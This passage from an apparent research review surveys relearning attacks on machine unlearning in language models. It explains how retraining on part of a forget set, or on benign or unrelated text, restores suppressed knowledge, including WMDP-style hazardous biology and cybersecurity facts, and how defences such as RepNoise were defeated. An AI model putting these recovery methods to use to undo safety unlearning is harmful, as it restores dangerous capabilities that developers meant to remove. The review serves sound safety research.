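Stone and Jupp simulated this in a network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 items, with 100 runs at each level of decay. The damage grew with the square of the decay, as the formula predicts. In that setting, relearning one set roughly doubles the error on the other. For example, if the weights have shrunk by half, the average error per held-out item rises from about 0.25 to about 0.5. Relearning also becomes almost certain to do harm as the network grows, again provided that the number of items grows with it. In *Forgetting facts*, a University of St Andrews press release about the work, Jupp attributes the difference between the two results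 to how the network forgets, since it learns and relearns in the same way in both.

This makes it harder to apply the theory to unlearning, which is neither random drift nor uniform decay. Gradient ascent and NPO use the forget set to compute the direction of the weight change, so the change depends on the items themselves, whereas the proof of recovery requires a change independent of them. Neither theorem settles whether retraining on half of a forget set will help or harm the other half, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

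### Mixed evidence from people

Hinton and Plaut predicted that if people learned two unrelated sets of associations together, later relearning one set would help restore the other, as long as the brain used the same units for both. They knew of no well-controlled study of this. They also warned that practice might strengthen the relearned answers so much that they would crowd out the others and mask any recovery.

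Stone, Hunkin and Hornby tested the idea in 2001 with a scrambled computer keyboard. According to Stone and Jupp, people learned where the letters were, had time to forget, and then relearned some of the positions. Their memory for the other positions also improved, by more than in a control condition that corresponds to learning new items. Stone and Jupp also cite two treatment studies of surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that mainly affects words with irregular spelling, as evidence of recovery in people.

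*What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) reached the opposite conclusion. Atkins distinguished models that adjust their weights to perform well on a whole set of items from models that store each item separately and add it to the rest. The first kind predicts that relearning part of a set will help the remainder, and the second predicts that it will harm it. Atkins ran four models of the second kind, and a new study broadly supported their predictions. This is evidence against optimisation as a model of human memory, but weaker evidence against the prediction for language models, because they are trained by gradient descent and so belong to the first kind.

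Research on part-set cueing has produced many more cases of harm. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and then try to recall it, some with a random selection of the words as hints. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018) explain in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* that the hints often make the remaining words harder to recall. The hints may keep coming to mind and block the other words, lead the person to suppress them, or disrupt the order in which the person had planned to recall the list. None of these explanations accounts for all the findings. These experiments differ from relearning in a network because the hints usually appear during the test, soon after people study the list, when they have forgotten little.

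Hints can help once people can no longer easily recall the circumstances in which they studied. Lehmer and Bäuml report that hints helped after a 48-hour delay, after an instruction to forget the list, and after people imagined themselves in another setting.

Trißl and Bäuml (2022), in *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information*, came closer to the network experiments by having people restudy part of the list before the test. Students studied 15 unrelated nouns, and after a delay some students restudied ten of the nouns. The researchers compared these students' recall of the other five nouns with that of students who had restudied nothing and were tested about as long after first studying the list.

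| Delay before restudy | Recall of the five held-out words | Recall without any restudy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| 30 minutes | 64.2% | 46.7% |

Restudy brought recall of the held-out words back to about the level that students reached right after first seeing the list. Students then forgot the words again at about the original rate. The pattern resembles free-lunch learning, but Trißl and Bäuml's explanation is that seeing a word again revives the mental context in which the person first studied it, and that context cues other words from the same list. This explanation does not require any weights to move back to their old values, so the experiment cannot confirm that people recover memories for the same reason as Hinton and Plaut's network.

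The keyboard result is open to a similar doubt. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory*, asked 35 students to memorise scenes made of miniature figures and then put eight of the figures back in place. Students placed 66% correctly with only the background as a guide, 78% when eight other figures stood in their original positions, and 56% when those eight stood in rows outside the scene. In a second experiment, with less closely related figures, those in their original positions still helped, but those in rows did no harm.

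Relearned letters on a keyboard are also in their original positions, so they may have served as landmarks for the other letters. Stone and Jupp acknowledge that an earlier finding of this kind, with words in a row, fits the keyboard result and has no obvious counterpart in their network models. Comparing relearned letters with new ones does not rule out this explanation, because new letters would be poor landmarks for the old layout.

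## Held-out facts return in Llama 3 after retraining on the rest

Deeb and Roger directly tested the second prediction, that held-out facts return, on a language model. They unlearned several hundred facts from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the remaining fifth.

### Facts that give no clue to one another

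The test works only if the retraining facts give no clue to the held-out ones, so Deeb and Roger built four datasets in which knowing some of the facts should not help with the others. Some tests of unlearning do not meet this condition. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that certain evaluations add substantial new information to the model.

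| Dataset | Example | Why the facts should be independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Each event has its own date |
| MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | The moving coil of a dynamometer wattmeter needs a circuit with high resistance | The held-out questions come from different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped, on knowledge useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | A strict filter for overlapping questions left 785 out of 3,260 |
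| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Names and years are random |

Llama had learned the material in the first three datasets during pretraining. The birthdays are invented, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 facts and unlearned all five using one of three methods: gradient difference (gradient ascent plus normal training on the retain set), RMU, or training on statements of every wrong answer to each question. They then retrained on four parts (628 facts) and held out the fifth. They did this twice, with a different part held out each time.

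They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They used plain statements of the facts for unlearning, but four-option multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. A method therefore had to suppress the fact itself, not only one wording of it.

The retraining ran for up to six passes through the 628 facts at each of six learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Deeb and Roger report the best held-out score from all these attempts, which inflates the result a little. As a control, they took a copy of Llama that had never been trained on any of the birthdays and retrained it on 628 of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the inflation is small and learning some birthdays barely helps the model with the others.

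The other three datasets have no such baseline, because every available copy of Llama had already learned their facts. Whether those facts are independent of one another depends on how well Deeb and Roger chose the questions, though the date of one event seems unlikely to reveal the dates of many others.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger measure the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

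The original model is also retrained, so that practice with multiple-choice questions benefits both models equally. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, so the second prediction held for them.

The recovery rate makes recovery look slightly more complete than it is because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means the retrained model scores about 56%. Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so the lead over guessing has shrunk from 39 points to 31. Retraining has therefore restored about 80% of the original lead, which is still most of the knowledge.

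Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but the held-out dates still returned after retraining. The facts often came back even when the unlearning objective left out the retain set. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why the methods failed.

They also attacked RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to resist fine-tuning. They searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and found settings where the protected model scored as well as the original did after fine-tuning. A less thorough search could have made the protection look effective.

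### Random drift cannot explain the recovery

Under the assumptions of Stone and Jupp, the fraction of a held-out item's error that relearning removes after random drift is the number of relearned items divided by the number of weights. For Llama 3 8B this gives

628 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000008

or roughly one part in ten million. A fact in a language model involves several words and many internal steps, so it might constrain the weights in more than one direction. If each fact fixed 1,000 separate directions, the predicted recovery would still be less than 0.01%. For half the error to disappear, each fact would have to fix more than six million.

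This is a rough calculation from a linear model, which Llama is not, and the formula describes squared error, while Deeb and Roger measured correct answers. But the recovery they found is about ten thousand times larger than even the more generous estimate, so random drift acting on independent facts cannot be the cause.

Unlearning, however, lowers the scores of all the right answers at once, and in a linear model this can produce a large recovery if the facts overlap even slightly. Suppose that lowering one right answer's score by 1 unit also lowers every other right answer's score by 0.01. If unlearning pushes each of 785 facts down by 1 unit, a held-out fact loses 1 unit directly and 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 units from the unlearning of the other facts, for a total of 8.84 units.

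Retraining the model until the other 628 facts are back at their original scores shrinks the held-out fact's loss to about 1.2 units, by the same projection that Stone and Jupp used, so 86% of the damage has gone. The calculation does not use the number of weights. The overlap of 0.01 is arbitrary, so it is a coincidence that 86% is close to Deeb and Roger's 88%. The example only shows that when a method unlearns hundreds of facts together, most of the damage to each one can come from a push they all share. Retraining on some of the facts reverses that push for the rest.

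### A shared habit of withholding

Deeb and Roger similarly suggest that unlearning leaves the facts in place and gives the model a general tendency not to produce them. Retraining on some of the facts would then remove this tendency and make the others accessible again. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger writes that retraining should make the model "try" to answer, which helps only if the information is still there. He describes current unlearning as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

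If this is right, retraining might fail to recover facts from a model that hides them selectively. Deeb and Roger built such a model to test this. They trained only the first half of Llama's layers on the random birthdays, until the model answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half whatever the model answered. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model could not just stop giving birthdays altogether.

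After this unlearning, the model answered 35% of the forget set and 82% of the retain set correctly. Retraining on part of the forget set quickly raised accuracy on the held-out birthdays to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model was meant to keep. Deeb and Roger needed many attempts to hide the facts this way, but they recovered them through retraining without repeated attempts.

The experiment shows that the attack can find knowledge known to be hidden, but not that it can find all hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect the attack to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, since exposing one fact would then leave the others hidden.

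Measurements inside models also suggest that retraining largely undoes what unlearning did. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked the representations of Llama 3.1 8B through unlearning and retraining. Most of the variation in these representations lies along a few directions that many inputs share. Unlearning mainly moved the representations along these directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but it reversed much less of the movement in other directions.

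They explain the difference with an approximate formula. After *t* steps of retraining, the fraction of the movement that has been reversed in a given direction is

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*t*)

where σ² is the amount of variation in that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with 100 times the variation recovers 100 times as fast. The formula treats the model as nearly linear, and it assumes that the retraining facts vary along the same main directions as the rest of the forget set.

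*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a similar reversal in a small network whose internal features researchers can read. Even when the fine-tuning material was unrelated to the erased item, the weights moved almost entirely back along the direction of the erasure. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also describes a shared shift that hides old facts together and later reverses, but in that paper ordinary fine-tuning causes it.

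### Fine-tuned facts are easier to remove

On the Random Birthdays dataset, retraining after RMU brought back most of the held-out birthdays, as it had with pretrained facts. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. The original model cannot score more than 100%, so held-out accuracy was also below 35%, close to the 31.2% of a model that had never seen the birthdays. By this test, these two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

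Deeb and Roger found this exception only after correcting a mistake. The first version of their dataset repeated some names with different birthdays, and retraining recovered those facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the pair replaced them, and the recovery after those two methods mostly disappeared. Roger concludes that experiments on invented facts taught by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. He also warns that the evidence comes from a single dataset.

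The exception matters because many studies teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Zhou's experiment on Qwen also used facts taught by fine-tuning. Such results may not apply to dangerous knowledge a model learns in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge from pretraining with knowledge from fine-tuning in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which process both images and text. They paired real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models had learned about the real people and places in pretraining, and the researchers taught them the invented ones by fine-tuning.

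They then applied NPO with identical settings to both kinds of knowledge. Performance on the fine-tuned knowledge fell sharply within the first pass through the forget set, but much more slowly on the pretrained knowledge. The average over eight unlearning methods showed the same pattern, though the gap was smaller because some methods barely worked and others ruined the model.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a difference. If fine-tuning changed the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, then subtracting Δ removes the new facts and restores everything the model knew before. A solution therefore exists, though an unlearning method may not find it. But no earlier set of weights contains all of the model's pretrained knowledge except the unwanted facts.

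They derive a minimum cost for the pretrained case. Suppose the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit can lower it by at most *K*. The weights must then move by at least γ/*K*. If other knowledge suffers in proportion to the square of that distance, its loss is at least

μγ² / (2*K*²) − ε₀γ / *K*

Here μ sets how steeply the damage grows, and ε₀ is the fastest rate at which a small change in the weights could improve the other knowledge. The minimum cost is positive if ε₀ is less than μγ/(2*K*). But the proof assumes that any movement of the weights away from their original values causes this growing damage, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong.

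Another limitation is that they both taught the invented facts and did the unlearning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may make fine-tuned knowledge unusually easy to reverse. They also measured how quickly correct answers disappeared, but did not test whether retraining could bring them back. Their results agree with Deeb and Roger's exception but do not confirm that fine-tuned facts are erased.

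*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that conflict with the exception, from repeating the held-out test on Llama 3 8B with the Random Birthdays dataset. After gradient ascent without a retain set, accuracy was 23.5%, and retraining raised it to 87.2%. After gradient difference, which had not unlearned the facts well to begin with, retraining raised accuracy from 64.9% to 80.2%. Deeb and Roger also found high recovery with the original version of the dataset, which had duplicate names, so a small difference in the data could matter. There is little evidence so far that unlearning can erase fine-tuned facts.

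### Newer methods resist the test better

Researchers have since designed unlearning methods with the held-out test in mind. Guo and colleagues suspected that ordinary unlearning changes a few layers, which then mask knowledge stored in the others. Their method, KUnBR, identifies the groups of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set. It puts each group back into the original model, freezes the surrounding layers and continues unlearning in that group, so that no other altered layers can mask its knowledge.

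Xiao and colleagues instead steered the unlearning away from the directions that many inputs share, because retraining reverses changes in those directions most easily. The table compares each team's new method with an older one on the same facts.

| Method and dataset | Original model | After unlearning | Held-out facts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Years (Guo and colleagues) | 63.2% | 26.5% | 67.7% |
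| KUnBR, Years (Guo and colleagues) | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| RMU, cybersecurity questions (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Best combination, cybersecurity questions (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The older methods failed again, which confirms Deeb and Roger's main result and extends it to NPO. The newer methods left held-out accuracy much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues' best combination also did little damage to general knowledge, lowering the model's MMLU score only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

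Even with these scores, the knowledge could still be in the weights. A method that avoids shared directions makes changes that are more specific to each fact, so retraining on other facts is less likely to reverse them. Deeb and Roger expected their attack to miss knowledge hidden this way.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model answered only 16.5% of the MMLU questions correctly after KUnBR had unlearned them. A model that had simply lost the facts should score about 25% by guessing, so the low score is another reason for caution. The model may have failed to give valid answers to some questions. But if it was avoiding the right options, it must still have contained information about which ones were right.

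### JensUn and the weakest recovery so far

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report even less recovery of pretrained facts. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original answers to other questions. It measures the distance from both goals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Early changes to the weights are small because the pressure to refuse is weak while the model still gives the refusal a very low probability. These small early changes help protect the model's other abilities.

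JensUn was tested on Llama 3.2 3B with 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The questions ask for a specific name, date or place, so guesses are rarely right. A fact counts as known if the model answers correctly for any of several wordings of the question. On this strict measure, JensUn lowered accuracy from 76% to 0%.

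Singh and colleagues then retrained the model on two of the topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered three correctly after 200 steps, eight after 600 and nine after 1,000. In a second test, they made the model unlearn the 20 Salem questions and retrained it on two, five or ten of them. After 1,000 steps, it correctly answered none of the 18 held-out questions, one of the 15 and one of the ten, respectively.

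Retraining on 40 of the answers removed little of the model's refusal to give the rest. This is hard to explain if the model withholds answers through a shared habit. JensUn teaches it the same refusal for every question, so retraining on some answers might have been expected to remove the refusal for the others. Either JensUn does more than add a refusal, or the retraining was too weak.

The attack was smaller than Deeb and Roger's, which used 628 facts. Singh and colleagues report it only for JensUn, so we can't tell how many answers it would have recovered after an older method. Nine out of 60 is 15%, about a fifth of the original 76%, so some knowledge was probably still in the weights. The researchers also stored the weights at lower precision, which has restored unlearned knowledge in other models, but the JensUn model still answered none of the questions.

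They did compare several methods under milder attacks. One group of models was trained for 600 steps on 200 questions and answers about unrelated subjects such as geography and sport, and another was trained on the retain set. Neither group was retrained on any of the forget set.

| Unlearning method | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
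|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence, 400 steps | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The KL method, which uses a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, allowed far more recovery than JensUn. Recovery also depended on the length of the unlearning. After 200 steps, JensUn had reduced accuracy to 0%, yet training on the retain set restored 23% of the answers. The missing facts were therefore still in the weights, even though no wording of the questions had revealed them. After gradient difference, training on unrelated facts restored almost half the forget set.

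## Training on unrelated material sometimes brings knowledge back

The questions about geography and sport contained none of the forgotten history answers, so it is not obvious why training on them should restore any. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) had already given a reason to expect such recovery. They argued that when any disturbed network with many weights begins to learn almost any new task, its weights first move closer to their old values.

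### The geometric argument

A network's state can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. A network that has learned task A perfectly is at point A. Forgetting moves it to a point B, on a sphere of radius *r* centered on A.

Training on an unrelated task then moves the network from B in a straight line towards a point C, where it would perform the new task perfectly. If the line enters the sphere, the network gets closer to A for a while. Harvey and Stone assume that a network closer to A performs better on task A.

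The line misses the inside of the sphere only if B lies on the side that faces C. If C is at a distance *d* from A, that side consists of the points whose direction from A is within an angle θ of the direction of C, where

cos θ = *r* / *d*

When C is far away, the unlucky side covers nearly half the circle in two dimensions but almost none of the sphere in many dimensions, because two random directions are then nearly always close to a right angle. If C is ten times as far from A as B is, Harvey and Stone's formula puts the chance that training starts by moving the network away from A at 47% with two weights, 16% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

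The geometry predicts an improvement that is almost certain but also slight and brief, unless C lies about as close to A as B does. In the same example, if B and C lie at right angles as seen from A, the network is closest to A about 1% of the way to C, when its distance from A has shrunk by only 0.5%. By 2% of the way, it is as far from A as when it started, and it ends up ten times as far away.

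### The effect in a small network

Harvey and Stone taught 100 associations to a copy of Hinton and Plaut's network, which has about 2,000 connections. They then disturbed it as Hinton and Plaut had, by training it on five new associations. Next, they trained it for 50 passes on another five new associations and tracked its errors on the original 100. They ran the experiment 380 times with different combinations of new associations.

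After one pass, performance on the original associations had improved in 241 runs (63.4%). After the fifth pass, the share fell below half. When Harvey and Stone instead added random noise of about the same size to the weights, 248 runs (65.3%) improved after one pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

The geometric argument predicts success far more often than this. For its formula to give failure in a third of runs with 2,000 connections, C would have to be more than 100 times as far from A as B is. It is more likely that some of the assumptions are wrong, and Harvey and Stone list four that may be:

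- Training seldom follows a straight line, because the error does not fall evenly in all directions.
- A disturbance that comes from learning another task does not push the weights in a random direction.
- Many settings of the weights perform the new task equally well. Training may head for the nearest one, whose position is then not independent of A.
- The disturbance may involve fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

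They also report Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that the new training may make the network's outputs less extreme. Less extreme outputs can lower the average squared error on the old task without restoring any particular association.

Unlearning does not push the weights in a random direction either, so it is more like the experiment in which the benefit soon faded than the one in which it lasted.

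### Benign relearning in language models

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) coined the term "benign relearning" for when a model regains unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain that knowledge. They used gradient ascent to make Zephyr-7B, an open model, unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Then they fine-tuned it on general paragraphs about the subjects of 15 questions, after filtering out anything that answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the model's replies to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after fine-tuning, close to the original level.

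The grade reflects how relevant a reply is to the question, and the unlearned model often wrote garbled text, so part of the rise may come from the model writing coherently again. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Hu, Fu and colleagues had Llama 2 memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, used unlearning to remove the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. The model then reproduced some of the excerpt word for word, although the facts contained none of its text.

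They also built a simpler test from lists of common first names. Llama 2 memorised the lists, in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", and then unlearned them. The researchers retrained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never appeared. Recovery depended on how strongly the model had linked the two names. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it for all 100 test prompts after 17 steps. With three repetitions it did so for 23% of prompts, and with one repetition it never did.

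Finally, they varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | Prompts for which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

The gibberish result is the closest these experiments come to Harvey and Stone's prediction. But the effect is small and comes from one artificial test, and even training on women's names worked twice as well.

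### Shared topic or shared sentence form

Unlike gibberish, women's names share both the subject of the forgotten lists and their form, a string of names. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of similarity in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Starting from a version of Llama 2 that had learned the whole set, they unlearned ten of the authors and tested whether the model could still give their full names. They compared two kinds of retraining material:

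| Material | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | Full name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956? | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti |
| Same topic, different form | Where was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | Kuwait City |
| Same form, different topic | Full name of an author born in Taipei in 1991? | Hsiao Yun-Hwa |

After 23 steps of retraining on same-form questions, the model gave 80% of the forgotten names, and after 47 steps it gave 70%. When retrained on same-topic questions, it gave none at any point, even though those questions spell out the authors' names. There were only ten authors, so one name changes the score by about ten points, but the difference between the two kinds of retraining is far larger.

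Yoon and colleagues also retrained a baseline model that had been trained on TOFU without the ten authors. It did not produce any of the names after either kind of retraining, so the names must have been in the unlearned model's weights.

The researchers think this happened because unlearning mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answers. Nearly every answer about a name begins with words such as "The full name of the author is". Every unlearning example lowers the probability of that opening, but only the examples about a particular author lower the probability of that author's name. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without retraining.

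They then tested the explanation by using GPT-4o to reword the forget-set questions so that the questions no longer had a common form. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, neither same-form retraining nor supplying the opening recovered any names. This is better evidence than the comparison of retraining sets alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the recovery disappeared.

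### Two checks on knowledge from pretraining

TOFU's facts are invented and taught by fine-tuning, so Yoon and colleagues also tested knowledge from pretraining. They made Llama 2 unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then retrained it either on prose about Harry Potter or on similar trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. The prose had little effect, even though it at least partly answered five of the ten test questions. The trivia about other worlds sometimes raised the model's score above its level before unlearning.

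If the retrained model scores higher than the original model, this suggests that the trivia also taught it how to answer such questions. Deeb and Roger controlled for this by retraining the original model too. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the improvement was recovered knowledge.

In the other check, the team made Zephyr-7B unlearn biomedical papers. They then took a passage about two enzymes and replaced its key terms with unrelated words, which gave sentences such as "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". About 24 steps of training on this nonsense almost fully restored the model's answers about the original passage. Training on nonsense questions in the test's format restored much less, so practice with that format cannot explain the result.

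The altered passage no longer contained the answers, but it still had the name of one of the enzymes and whole phrases from the original. The test also had only five questions, so the result is weak evidence that form alone can bring knowledge back.

### Closer text, more recovery

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with BLUR, a benchmark that ranks retraining text by how closely it relates to the forget set. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, for example, the most closely related text describes Harry Potter himself, less related text covers wizards and magic, and the least related is Lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler.

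The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much of the original model's answer reappears. All three models had undergone gradient ascent.

| Forget set | After unlearning | Closest text | Looser text | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

More closely related text restored more knowledge in each case, while Lorem ipsum did almost nothing for Harry Potter and lowered the score for famous people. But topic alone cannot explain the recovery. Text about car brands, which have little to do with the careers of actors and presidents, worked nearly as well for famous people as text about films and celebrities, and after NPO it worked slightly better.

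Yoon and colleagues found that the comparison was flawed because the retraining sets differed in size. Each model went through its set once, so a larger set gave more updates. They repeated the tests with equal numbers of updates and took each model's best score during retraining. Most of the advantage of text closer to the forgotten material disappeared, and on Harry Potter, Lorem ipsum restored about as much knowledge as the other two sets.

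They attribute this to sentence form, because Lorem ipsum was about as similar in form to the Harry Potter questions as the other texts were. Their similarity score is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and 1 means identical. The scores for Harry Potter were 0.189 for the closest text, 0.177 for the looser one and 0.182 for Lorem ipsum. The scores are almost the same, which fits equal recovery, but they are so low that they can hardly explain why any recovery happened. The rerun is good evidence against BLUR's ranking by topic, but weaker evidence that form is the cause.

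### Irrelevant text that restored nothing

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found no recovery from irrelevant text. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, using a relative of RMU that pushes the representations of all the forget texts in one chosen direction. They then fine-tuned the model on five to 1,000 passages. Passages from the forget set or from closely related papers brought the knowledge back, but Wikipedia articles did not.

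Two features of the design made it more likely that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text would fail to bring the knowledge back. The retain set also consisted of Wikipedia text, so the unlearning had explicitly preserved the model's representations of such text, and fine-tuning on more of it may have had little to restore. The instructions also differed. The model learned to write a research article or a software page in the cases where the knowledge returned, and a Wikipedia article in the case where it did not.

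The fine-tuning material could also come from a largely unrelated subject. After unlearning that pushed representations in a random direction, fine-tuning on just five cybersecurity passages raised accuracy on biology questions from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the original 63.9%. The unlearning had shifted the representations of both subjects in the same direction. When Dang and colleagues used a direction with a meaning, such as truthfulness, the five passages raised biology accuracy to at most 34.3%, so a shared shift doesn't guarantee that a few examples will reverse it.

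### What the two sets of data have to share

These results are easier to reconcile if similarity means that two texts depend on the same weights, whatever their topic or form. In one small step of training on a new example, the change in a forgotten fact's score is roughly

η × *e* × (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

Here η is the learning rate, *e* is the model's error on the new example, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the two scores, which measure how each score changes with each weight. The dot product of the gradients, called the tangent kernel, is large when the same weights strongly affect both scores. A forgotten fact can return only if the gradients overlap in the right direction and the model makes an error on the new example that training can correct.

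Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied a simpler kind of model in which the shared weights are easy to find. A knowledge-graph embedding stores a fact such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw" using one row of numbers for each of its three parts. Unlearning the fact shifts the rows for Curie and Warsaw, which also damages other facts about them. Training on those other facts moves the rows back, and the forgotten fact returns too. Because the remaining facts can partly reveal the missing ones, Fazel and colleagues also tested a model trained without the forgotten facts and updated in the same way. The unlearned models improved more on the forgotten facts than this baseline did.

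In the graph, the recovery came mainly through shared people and places, and the shared relation "born in" contributed little. People and places are closer to topic than to form, so this result is the opposite of what Yoon and colleagues found. Both results are consistent with the formula, because what returns depends on which weights the unlearning disturbed and which of those the new training repairs.

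In TOFU, both conditions held for the same-form questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the gradients for these questions overlapped with those for the forgotten questions much more than the gradients for same-topic questions did. Unlearning had also damaged answers about authors the model was supposed to keep, so there was plenty for retraining on those authors to repair. These answers' overlap with the correct ones was only 0.10, compared with 0.41 when the forget set had been reworded.

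The model may have had little error left to correct, which would fit the Wikipedia result but can't fully explain it. In Singh and colleagues' tests, training on the retain set brought back much of the forget set after gradient difference, but far less after RMU. The unlearning method may therefore explain part of Dang and colleagues' negative result.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar explanation of benign relearning, in which the new text is more strongly coupled to the hidden knowledge than to the answers that replaced it. But this explanation covers only knowledge taught by fine-tuning, because its approximation does not describe pretraining. Its formula also describes only one small training step, so it does not predict how far recovery will go over hundreds of steps.

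None of these experiments clearly supports the geometric argument. If a step towards almost any new task were enough to bring knowledge back, training on same-topic questions should have restored at least a few of the authors' names, and the choice of text should have mattered much less. The argument also predicts only a slight improvement when the new task's solution is far away, but the successful texts often restored most of the lost answers.

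The gibberish and Lorem ipsum results do not rule it out, but a language model uses the same weights for meaningless text as for everything else it writes. Gradient ascent can damage a model's general ability to produce text, and almost any training might repair some of that damage. A fair test would add random noise to a language model's weights, as Harvey and Stone did with their small network, and then train the model on text whose gradients do not overlap with those of the lost facts.

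## Forgetting that hides facts quickly and erodes them slowly

Further training can bring lost facts back, but training on new material is also a common reason a model loses them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues, describes a single training run that did both. Recall of old facts collapsed as the model began to learn new ones, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly declined. As in Zhou's Qwen experiment, where the recovery was milder, the old facts never reappeared in the training text, so the ones that returned must have been in the weights all along.

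### A collapse that reverses

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, and each attribute had between 127 and 221 possible answers. The researchers split these answers at random into two halves. All answers for the 2,000 people in group A came from the first half, and those for the 2,000 people in group B came from the second. Once the model had learned every fact, they fine-tuned it only on 500 new people.

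When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers all came from the second half, recall of group B fell little at first, but recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered, and then slowly eroded. In a second version of the transformer, which also had the feed-forward layers that real language models use, recall of group A fell to 53%, climbed back to 93% and later eroded to 75%.

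Even at the lowest point, the model could still tell the people in group A apart. When limited to first-half answers, it ranked the right one first for 86% of their facts. It was ranking answers from the other half above the right ones.

### How one push hides many facts

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a network simple enough to analyse. It stores each fact as a link from a key, which stands for the subject and the question, to an answer. Every key is a mixture of two parts:

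*k* = √α × *μ* + √(1 − α) × *e*

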